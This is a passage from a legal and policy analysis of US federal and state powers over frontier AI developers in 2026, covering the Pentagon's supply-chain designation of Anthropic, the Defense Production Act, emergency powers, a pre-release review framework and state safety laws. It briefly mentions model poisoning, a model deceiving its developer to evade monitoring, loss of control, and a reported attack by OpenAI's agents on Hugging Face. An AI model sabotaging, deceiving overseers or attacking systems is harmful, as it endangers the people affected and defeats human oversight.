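Both statutes concern what the government buys. Neither lets an official stop a company from training a model, releasing it to the public or selling it to a bank. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity went much further, and the government's lawyers conceded in court that no statute supported it. The ban was the only part of his announcement that could have shut down a frontier model, because Anthropic might have been unable to operate if contractors had obeyed it in full. Amazon, for example, sells cloud services to the military and also supplies Anthropic with computing power.

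A lawful exclusion can still do serious damage. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. But a threat of this kind works only on a developer that wants government business or has customers who do. It also need not serve safety. Hegseth used the power against Anthropic, which insisted on keeping two restrictions it considered necessary for safety, and another developer could reasonably conclude that it is wiser to have none. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

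### The case for the Pentagon and the case for Anthropic

Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. It challenged the § 3252 designation and Trump's directive before Lin in California, and the § 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit. In both cases it argued that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public statements, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it due process. It also said that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the statutes and acted arbitrarily.

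The Pentagon replied that Hegseth had acted well within his discretion and had not retaliated (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*). It took its reasons from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary then negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto".

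Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, made a more general version of the argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote that the military faces real uncertainty when the supplier of a critical AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a good reason to choose a different supplier, and Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could do so. The lawsuits were about whether Hegseth could go further and treat the company as a security threat.

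Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, meaning that she ruled without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute.

She found evidence of retaliation in the government's own documents. Michael had written that the risk increased because Anthropic was acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The company had kept the same restrictions for two years while the Pentagon praised its work and granted it a top-secret facility clearance. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

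The government's technical case also weakened during the litigation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or switch off a Claude model once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version before delivery. Lin answered that many suppliers of defence software could do the same, and noted that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it.

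Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly about contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. Nothing in the record showed that he had considered a less intrusive measure, and Michael had written the risk assessment that the rules assign to the intelligence under secretary.

Section 3252 contains a clause that restricts court review when the government limits disclosure of its reasons, but the court still ruled against the designation. Before the ruling, a Lawfare analysis had argued that the clause might protect only the decision to keep information secret, and that Anthropic had other ways to bring a court challenge anyway.

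Anthropic lost one important claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude. Lin ruled that the company had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority. She blocked the agencies from carrying out his directive because it was retaliatory, but left them free to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way

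The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April, while the United States was at war with Iran, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the § 4713 designation, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

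The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic filed a second petition in case the new decision affected its first one (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court combined the two petitions.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The judges also rejected the claims about free speech and fair process.

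The judges' disagreement over the statute was mostly about the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes both opinions at length. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies and had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Katsas, writing for the majority, took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Under this reading, a supplier that enforces limits on how the military may use its product is controlling the product's operation, so it can be a supply-chain risk even if it is honest about the limits.

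Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The text partly supports both readings. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often interpret a general word in light of the words around it, which favours Henderson. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list and wrote "any person" where the older law has "adversary", which favours the majority. Henderson probably has the better account of what Congress was worried about in 2018, though the majority's reading of the words Congress enacted is possible.

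The difference between "adversary" and "any person" also helps explain why Lin and the D.C. Circuit reached opposite results on the definition. It does not explain their disagreement about retaliation, because both courts considered the same dispute and officials. CCIA notes that the majority called for "more deference" to the Pentagon on national security. Lin had also accepted that she owed the government deference, but thought its stated reasons were a pretext.

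For now, the § 4713 designation is valid and the § 3252 designation is not. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the case to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

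Trump's example became stronger after he gave it. On 14 September, Lin's judgment against the government was the only final ruling on the designation. Eleven days later, a federal appeals court sided with the government, but the decision it approved was only about whom the Pentagon buys from.

### Could the Defense Production Act force a company to hand over a model?

Hegseth's other threat involved the DPA, which gives the government more direct control over companies. Congress passed it in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that the president could steer industrial production towards the military. The legal test is fairly easy to meet, because the president need only consider an order necessary or appropriate to promote "national defense", and no foreign country has to be involved. Congress has since widened the definition of that term to include protecting critical infrastructure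 and preparing for emergencies.

However, most of the Act is temporary. Its powers to prioritise orders, allocate resources and demand information lapse unless Congress renews them, which it does for a few years at a time. The 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so Hegseth's threat five months later relied on a further extension, and any order Trump issued now would too.

A priority order, under 50 U.S.C. § 4511, makes a company accept a government contract and perform it ahead of its other work. If Anthropic had too little computing power to serve both the Pentagon and its commercial customers, such an order could put the Pentagon first. Hegseth's demand was more unusual, because Anthropic was already willing to supply Claude and he wanted to remove two of its conditions.

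Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a company may generally reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply (15 C.F.R. § 700.13). Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were established terms, since the military had used Claude under them from the beginning, and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

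The Pentagon would have had a decent answer. Lin found that the two restrictions were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems. Removing them would have required no engineering, and the Pentagon would have received the same software under a contract with two fewer clauses. Commerce can also direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise refuse. The government's case would have been harder if Claude's training had made it refuse the tasks the Pentagon had in mind. Hegseth would then have been asking Anthropic to build a new model, and the Act's text gives much less support for ordering a company to create a product it does not make.

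Hegseth never issued the DPA order, so no court has ruled on any of this. But his threat to issue it counted against him in the case over the designation. Lin pointed out that within a few days he had proposed both the order, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and the designation, which treated it as a danger to national security. She took this as evidence that he did not really fear sabotage.

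The same rules generally let a company reject an order for an item that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. An AI lab could rely on this to withhold an unreleased model from the Pentagon, unless Commerce directed otherwise. A priority order that the lab had to fill would give one more user access to a dangerous model, which is the opposite of what Amodei was asking for in September.

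### Could the Act stop a training run?

The allocation power in § 4511 is a better candidate. It lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, on whatever conditions he considers necessary. Under Commerce's rules, an allocation order can be a directive, which can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to stop using certain materials or facilities. On its face, this could cover a data centre. For example, the president might direct a developer to use its chips for military work for six months, which would stop the training run on those chips.

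This allocation power may be the closest thing in existing law to a domestic power to halt a frontier model, but relying on it would be risky. Congress designed allocation for shortages. In 2020, for example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country during the COVID-19 pandemic. A president who wanted to stop a model because it was dangerous would have no shortage to manage, and would have to present a safety order as a decision about scarce computing power. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he would also have to find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the military cannot get enough of it without serious disruption. If he ordered the chips to sit idle, a judge would probably ask how the order promotes supply.

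The penalties are also modest. A person who wilfully disobeys such an order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but executives would take the prison term seriously. The government could also ask a court for an injunction.

The Act is much more useful for finding out what companies are doing. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4555, the president can demand reports, issue subpoenas and inspect a company's records, premises and property when he needs the information to administer the Act. Joe Biden used this power in his October 2023 order on AI to make developers report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was above the largest training runs known at the time. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected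 the model weights, and the results of their safety tests.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Trump ended the duty to report when he revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. The revocation did not change the power in the statute, so he could sign a similar order without asking Congress as long as that part of the DPA is in force.

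Such an order would address one of the hardest problems in Amodei's proposal, because it could cover a model that a company uses only internally. The power to inspect premises might even support short visits by government evaluators. Critics of Biden's order argued that Congress meant § 4555 for surveys of industrial capacity, such as how many factories can make a certain part, and not for permanent supervision of an industry. The objection has some force, since officials must tie the information to the Act's purposes, and it would be stronger against evaluators who stayed for years. Even if a court upheld the reporting requirement, officials would need a different power to stop a training run that a report showed to be dangerous.

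Under 50 U.S.C. § 4558, a permanent part of the DPA, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between competing companies when national defence is under threat. Companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not achieve the purpose. Trump could try to use this to let AI companies agree on a slower pace, which Amodei had described as legally difficult. It would not help with a company that declined to join.

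### Why emergency powers need a foreign link

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the legal basis for most American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. He can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, but the Supreme Court has ruled that the law does not authorise tariffs. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so companies have much more to fear from breaching IEEPA than the DPA.

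It covers a wide range of foreign dealings. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already prohibit some "cloud-based services". The president could probably use the same method to order American developers to stop providing a model to Russian companies, without having to argue that remote access is an export. But the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the letter Commerce sent to Anthropic, so it would have to write its restrictions differently.

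The exemption for informational materials is a bigger obstacle. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3), often called the Berman Amendment, the president cannot use IEEPA to regulate the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. Congress wanted to prevent presidents from cutting off books, films and news along with ordinary trade, and a chatbot's answers look a lot like those materials. The government's best response is that the Treasury has applied the exemption only to material that already exists, whereas a model writes its answer after the user asks. It could also argue that a working computer attack is a tool and not a publication. Both arguments are reasonable, but they would support a narrow restriction on dangerous outputs better than a ban on a whole model.

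Trump has lost on this exemption before. In May 2019, in Executive Order 13873, he used IEEPA to declare an emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. The next year he relied on the same emergency to try to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Two federal judges blocked the ban, partly because the videos shared on TikTok were informational materials. Congress passed a separate law against the app in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it. The episode is a fairly close precedent for September's argument, since Trump claimed he already had the power but ended up needing a new statute.

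Executive Order 13873 remains useful against foreign technology. Its implementing rules let Commerce prohibit transactions involving technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs. Those adversaries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In 2024 Commerce used the rules to ban the sale of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It could try the same with a Chinese AI service, subject to the exemption. Harvard Law Review found the order a poor basis for the June restrictions on Anthropic, an American company whose technology was going abroad, because the order deals with foreign technology coming into the country.

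A purely domestic training run is harder still to fit into these rules. Suppose an American developer trains a model in its own data centre in Texas and uses it only to speed up its own research. A determined lawyer could find foreign connections, since the developer probably has some foreign shareholders and engineers, and a factory in Taiwan probably made its chips. IEEPA refers to "any interest" that a foreign national has in property, and officials have usually read those words broadly. But the president would also need a threat from abroad, and if the danger is that the developer loses control of its own model, the threat is domestic.

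The government could instead argue that China might steal the model. That would be a real foreign threat, and it could justify restrictions on foreign access to the weights or on dealings with suspected thieves, but not an order that an American company stop training. Biden's order on AI reflected the same limit. He relied on the DPA for reports from American developers, and on IEEPA only for a plan to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who were training large models.

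One emergency power does not depend on foreign property. Under 47 U.S.C. § 606, part of the Communications Act of 1934, the president can close facilities for "wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Lawyers have long argued about whether this would allow a president to shut down parts of the internet. A data centre that serves a chatbot to the public might count as a wire communication facility. The developer in Texas has a better defence, because training a model for its own use involves little communication.

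## Must a developer let anyone test or approve a model before release?

No federal law requires an AI developer to get government approval for a model, or let the government test it, before releasing it in the United States. The Trump administration set up a system of pre-release review by executive order, but participation is officially voluntary. Officials have had more influence over releases than the order gives them, mainly because they have other powers that developers have reason to fear. The clearest binding duties on frontier developers come from the laws of three states, which the president does not control and has tried to weaken.

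### What the June order set up

Most of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 as Executive Order 14409, is about protecting computer systems. Trump told agencies to strengthen federal networks, help rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools, and work with industry on finding and patching software flaws. He also told prosecutors to give priority to AI-assisted hacking. Section 3 of the order deals with the review of new models, which has four steps:

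1. Officials develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects military networks, decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
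4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model to find their own weaknesses first.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The public could wait longer than 30 days if the partners also need time. The review could also be much shorter, because 30 days is the maximum.

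Trump gave the design work to the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult the White House's national cyber director and science adviser, and the Commerce Department. These agencies fit an order about hacking, but they would be a strange choice for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The order's definition would cover a model with that ability only if it was also good at hacking. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, a concern of Biden's 2023 order, towards security against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

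Section 3 of the order also gives the government no way to fail a model and does not require the developer to fix problems that testers find. The review lets officials learn about a model early, but any further action depends on persuasion or another law.

### The promise not to require licences

The last clause of Section 3 of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the order.

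They contradict the order's spirit, but probably not its legal terms. The clause applies only to section 3, so officials cannot cite that section as authority for a licensing system. They can still use a licensing power that Congress gave them elsewhere, and section 5 expressly preserves every department's existing legal authority. Commerce relied on export-control law, so it did not need section 3. Anthropic could not have enforced the promise anyway, because section 5 also denies anyone a right to sue the government over the order.

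Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks objected, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The leaked draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* contains the licensing sentence word for word, so the clause was not a late concession to the industry.

Accounts differ on how much else changed. BGR describes the June order as "scaled-back", while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the May draft "nearly identical". Lennett's description is more accurate on whether a developer needs permission, because even the May draft, which Trump thought went too far, would have left developers free to refuse.

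### The testers Commerce already had

The government had been testing unreleased models before Trump signed the order. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, access to their major new models "prior to and following their public release". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that examined Anthropic's safeguards in June, now does this testing. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Commerce announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

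CAISI depends on the companies' cooperation. NIST is a standards and measurement agency with no general power to regulate AI companies, so CAISI cannot demand a model or block its release. The Congressional Research Service points out two other weaknesses in the 2024 agreements: they did not provide for informing the public about the testing, and they left out some frontier companies. The May agreements left out fewer of them.

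Under the order, NIST, which houses CAISI, is only one of the bodies that the lead agencies consult. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues for building the new review around CAISI because it already evaluates models before release and works with American allies. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that CAISI lead the evaluations and that Congress define each agency's role by statute.

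There is a reasonable case for the NSA. Its staff know a great deal about hacking, and publishing the exact tests might help someone train a model to get around them. But that risk is a much weaker reason to keep the rest of the process secret, and expertise in hacking gives the NSA no advantage in judging unrelated dangers. A civilian agency could also explain its decisions in public more easily.

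### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but that day it restricted the model to selected partners, before the new process existed. It had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities in advance. Altman publicly called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as possible. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

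How much control officials had over the list of users is less clear. OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that it sent officials a list. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (2026) that officials had to approve access case by case. Accounts of the request itself also differ. OpenAI says that officials asked it to stagger the release, while SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) says that the White House "told" it to.

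The difference between a request and an order may not have mattered much to OpenAI, given what had just happened to Anthropic. Agreeing delayed general availability by less than two weeks and let OpenAI keep control over the details. Nobody has published evidence that an official threatened OpenAI with an export order.

OpenAI may also have thought a limited release was sensible, so its agreement is weaker evidence of pressure than Anthropic's shutdown. But Altman's message makes it hard to believe that the company would have chosen the same schedule on its own.

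### What is known about the framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, the Office of the National Cyber Director reviewed the framework with more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Yicai was less sure that the arrangement was final, because participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting.

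The White House decided not to publish the framework, although Trump's order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework itself. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found the same on 13 October. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended the August meetings or heard about them.

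Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the terms. A covered model must be closed, meaning the developer does not release the weights. It must also have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose risks to national security, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. This description is broader than the order, which covered only cyber capabilities. It may be a loose summary of the classified threshold, or officials may have left themselves room to consider other dangers.

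Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release rather than early versions. This makes testing more realistic because reviewers see nearly the same model and safeguards as the public will. But the developer may have been using a powerful version internally for months before the government sees it. Yicai reported that the White House had not put any single official in charge of the review, and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick were leading it jointly.

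Under one term, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the review, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan suggests that this refers to the developer's own staff. If so, a company that signed up would have to restrict its internal use of a new model while the government examined it, which would address a gap in many earlier proposals. However, the order calls for protections against leaks and "insider risk" when the government gets access to a model, so the limit may instead apply to government employees and not affect the developer's internal use. The public cannot tell which reading is right without the text.

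Officials left out open-weight models, and the framework states that nothing in it restricts such models after release. An American developer could therefore avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, though it would give up much of its control over the product. The review also doesn't cover the Chinese open models that worry Washington. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the process relied on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", and that China did not care about that (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

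Some open-weight developers also dislike being left out of the framework. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that look government-approved. If hospitals or banks start asking whether the federal government has reviewed a model, the framework could affect the market even for companies it does not cover.

Early access could also give some companies a commercial advantage. For example, a bank that can use a new model to look for its own weaknesses before criminals get the model is better off than one that can't. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear which organisations would be "trusted partners" or whether foreign governments could qualify. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of officials granting early access to the Republican National Committee but not to its Democratic counterpart.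 There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but such favouritism would be hard to detect if the selection were secret.

### Is this licensing under another name?

Conner's article in Lawfare calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". He had made the same argument in the article for the Center for American Progress, where he is vice president for technology policy, so the two articles represent one person's view. The centre is liberal and often opposes Trump, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and thought the result might be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, described it to Yicai as "soft compliance", in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a security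 risk.

In a real licensing system, a developer could read the criteria, apply, and usually appeal a refusal. Under the June arrangement, OpenAI waited for officials before its full launch, as it might under licensing, but it had no criteria to read and no way to appeal. That makes it harder for a company to plan than licensing would, and it is worse for safety if officials use their influence for other purposes. Five Democratic senators complained to the White House about this before the August meeting. They asked for the standards it used to evaluate models and its reasons for restricting Anthropic, and called for transparent rules instead of shifting, improvised instructions.

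Calling the framework "licensing" is still somewhat of an overstatement. Conner's main examples, the Anthropic shutdown and the limited release of GPT-5.6, both date from June, before officials had finished the framework. They are good evidence of what the administration can get from a developer when it wants to, but much weaker evidence of how an ordinary review under the August terms would end.

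A developer that refuses to take part faces no formal penalty, since Trump's order does not create a fine or a ban. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by major developers as one way the scheme could fail, along with criteria that are too narrow and reviews that are too short. The practical risk of refusing depends on what else the government could do to that company.

The threat is strongest against a developer with foreign customers, foreign engineers or military contracts. It would be much weaker against a company that employed only Americans and used a new model only for its own research, even though such a company might be building the most dangerous system.

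Anthropic's experience is the closest example of what happens when a developer refuses, but it is an imperfect one. According to Sacks, the company rejected a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 before Commerce acted. That dispute was over a model already on sale, and Anthropic could not have refused the framework because officials had not yet written it. No developer is known to have openly declined a review since August. Companies also have reasons other than fear to join, including the government's help in finding flaws and some protection from blame if a reviewed model later causes harm.

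The White House Accord of 29 September did not make the review compulsory either. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord's independent audits would go further than the reported August terms, which concern review by officials.

### Does the Super Intelligence Force have powers of its own?

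Five days after the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on social media. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) will lead it. Trump said it would coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will reach out to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) says he did not specify what powers it would have.

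The task force almost certainly has no powers that bind a company. The president can set it up and tell officials to cooperate with it, but only Congress can give it authority to inspect a laboratory, fine a developer or stop a release. Trump had named the Space Force as a model in September 2026. He could call for that new military service, but Congress had to pass a law to create it, which it did in December 2019.

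The task force's members keep the powers of their existing offices. The most useful are those of the FTC, which can investigate companies and sue them over unfair or deceptive practices. But those powers belong to the commission, and its chairman's seat on the task force does not change their limits. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, which can warn others about a threat but do not regulate American businesses.

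Better coordination could still help. In June, one part of the government was designing a voluntary review while another was preparing an emergency export order. A task force might get the NSA's test results to Commerce faster, or give developers one place to report a problem. It would make existing powers easier to use but would not create new ones.

### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for developers of frontier models. These laws are closer than any federal measure to the general safety rules that Trump called unnecessary. State officials enforce them, and the president cannot tell those officials whom to investigate or when to stop.

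California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure Biden used for his reporting requirement. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The computing threshold is easy to measure but may exclude some dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

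A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve particular dangers, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that.

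SB 53 also covers internal deployment. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. This gives the state regular information about a stage that the federal framework may barely cover, but the state relies on the developers' assessments and does not test the models itself.

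Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term is narrowly defined. Its loss-of-control category, for example, covers only events in which someone is killed or injured. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the attack.

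California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A fine of that size is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the full set of duties. The publicity from a case might worry a developer more than the fine, especially if the case showed that the company had ignored its own published framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The 72-hour deadline is an improvement on California's 15 days if an incident might spread or happen again at another company.

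Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. This law comes closest to requiring outside testing before release, but a yearly audit doesn't test each model before release, and a developer may release several frontier models between audits.

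These three laws rely on disclosure, and none requires a state official to approve a model. California's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Trump began trying to limit state regulation of AI before the dispute with Anthropic. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes as an attempt to check state laws. The order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge those laws in court, and required agencies to withhold certain federal funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. According to ExecutiveGov's *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive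 State AI Laws*, the task force targets laws that are "unconstitutional, preempted, or otherwise unlawful".

The order did not cancel any state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one (pre-emption), but an executive order like this one is not such a law. The task force therefore has to convince a judge that a state law conflicts with an act of Congress, a rule made under one, or the Constitution.

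Federal pre-emption of SB 53 or the RAISE Act is difficult to argue because Congress has not passed a general AI safety law that they could conflict with. The administration's reluctance to regulate frontier models also makes state rules harder to displace.

The Justice Department could also argue that one state is in effect regulating a national industry, which would interfere with commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. A state that can set conditions for pork sold within its borders can probably set similar ones for AI models.

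Free speech may be the better ground for challenging SB 53. The law makes companies publish their views on the risks of their own products, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. California could answer that a developer's safety procedures are closer to facts about a hazardous product than to opinions on a political controversy. That argument seems good for incident reports but somewhat weaker for frameworks in which a company has to explain its judgement about speculative dangers.

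Congress could settle the matter by passing a law that overrides the states. The Senate refused to do so in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline for a single national standard. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, said he wanted it in law "this year", according to Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*.

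OpenAI and Anthropic disagree on the terms under which Congress should override state AI laws. OpenAI supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues that similar laws in a few large states can become a de facto standard for Congress to adopt. Anthropic opposes overriding state safety laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong, according to Yicai. The two positions could lead to similar statutes if Congress copied the strictest state requirements, but would differ sharply if it overrode the states first and weakened the duties later.

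Several federal proposals would go beyond disclosure. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require developers of certain models to have them evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes security testing of frontier models. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian agency, where co-sponsor Lori Trahan says that oversight "can be seen and questioned". Congress had not enacted a law to override state laws by early December 2026. California's law was still in force, and New York had opened registration for developers its law will cover from January.

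## When could an AI company or its executives be prosecuted?

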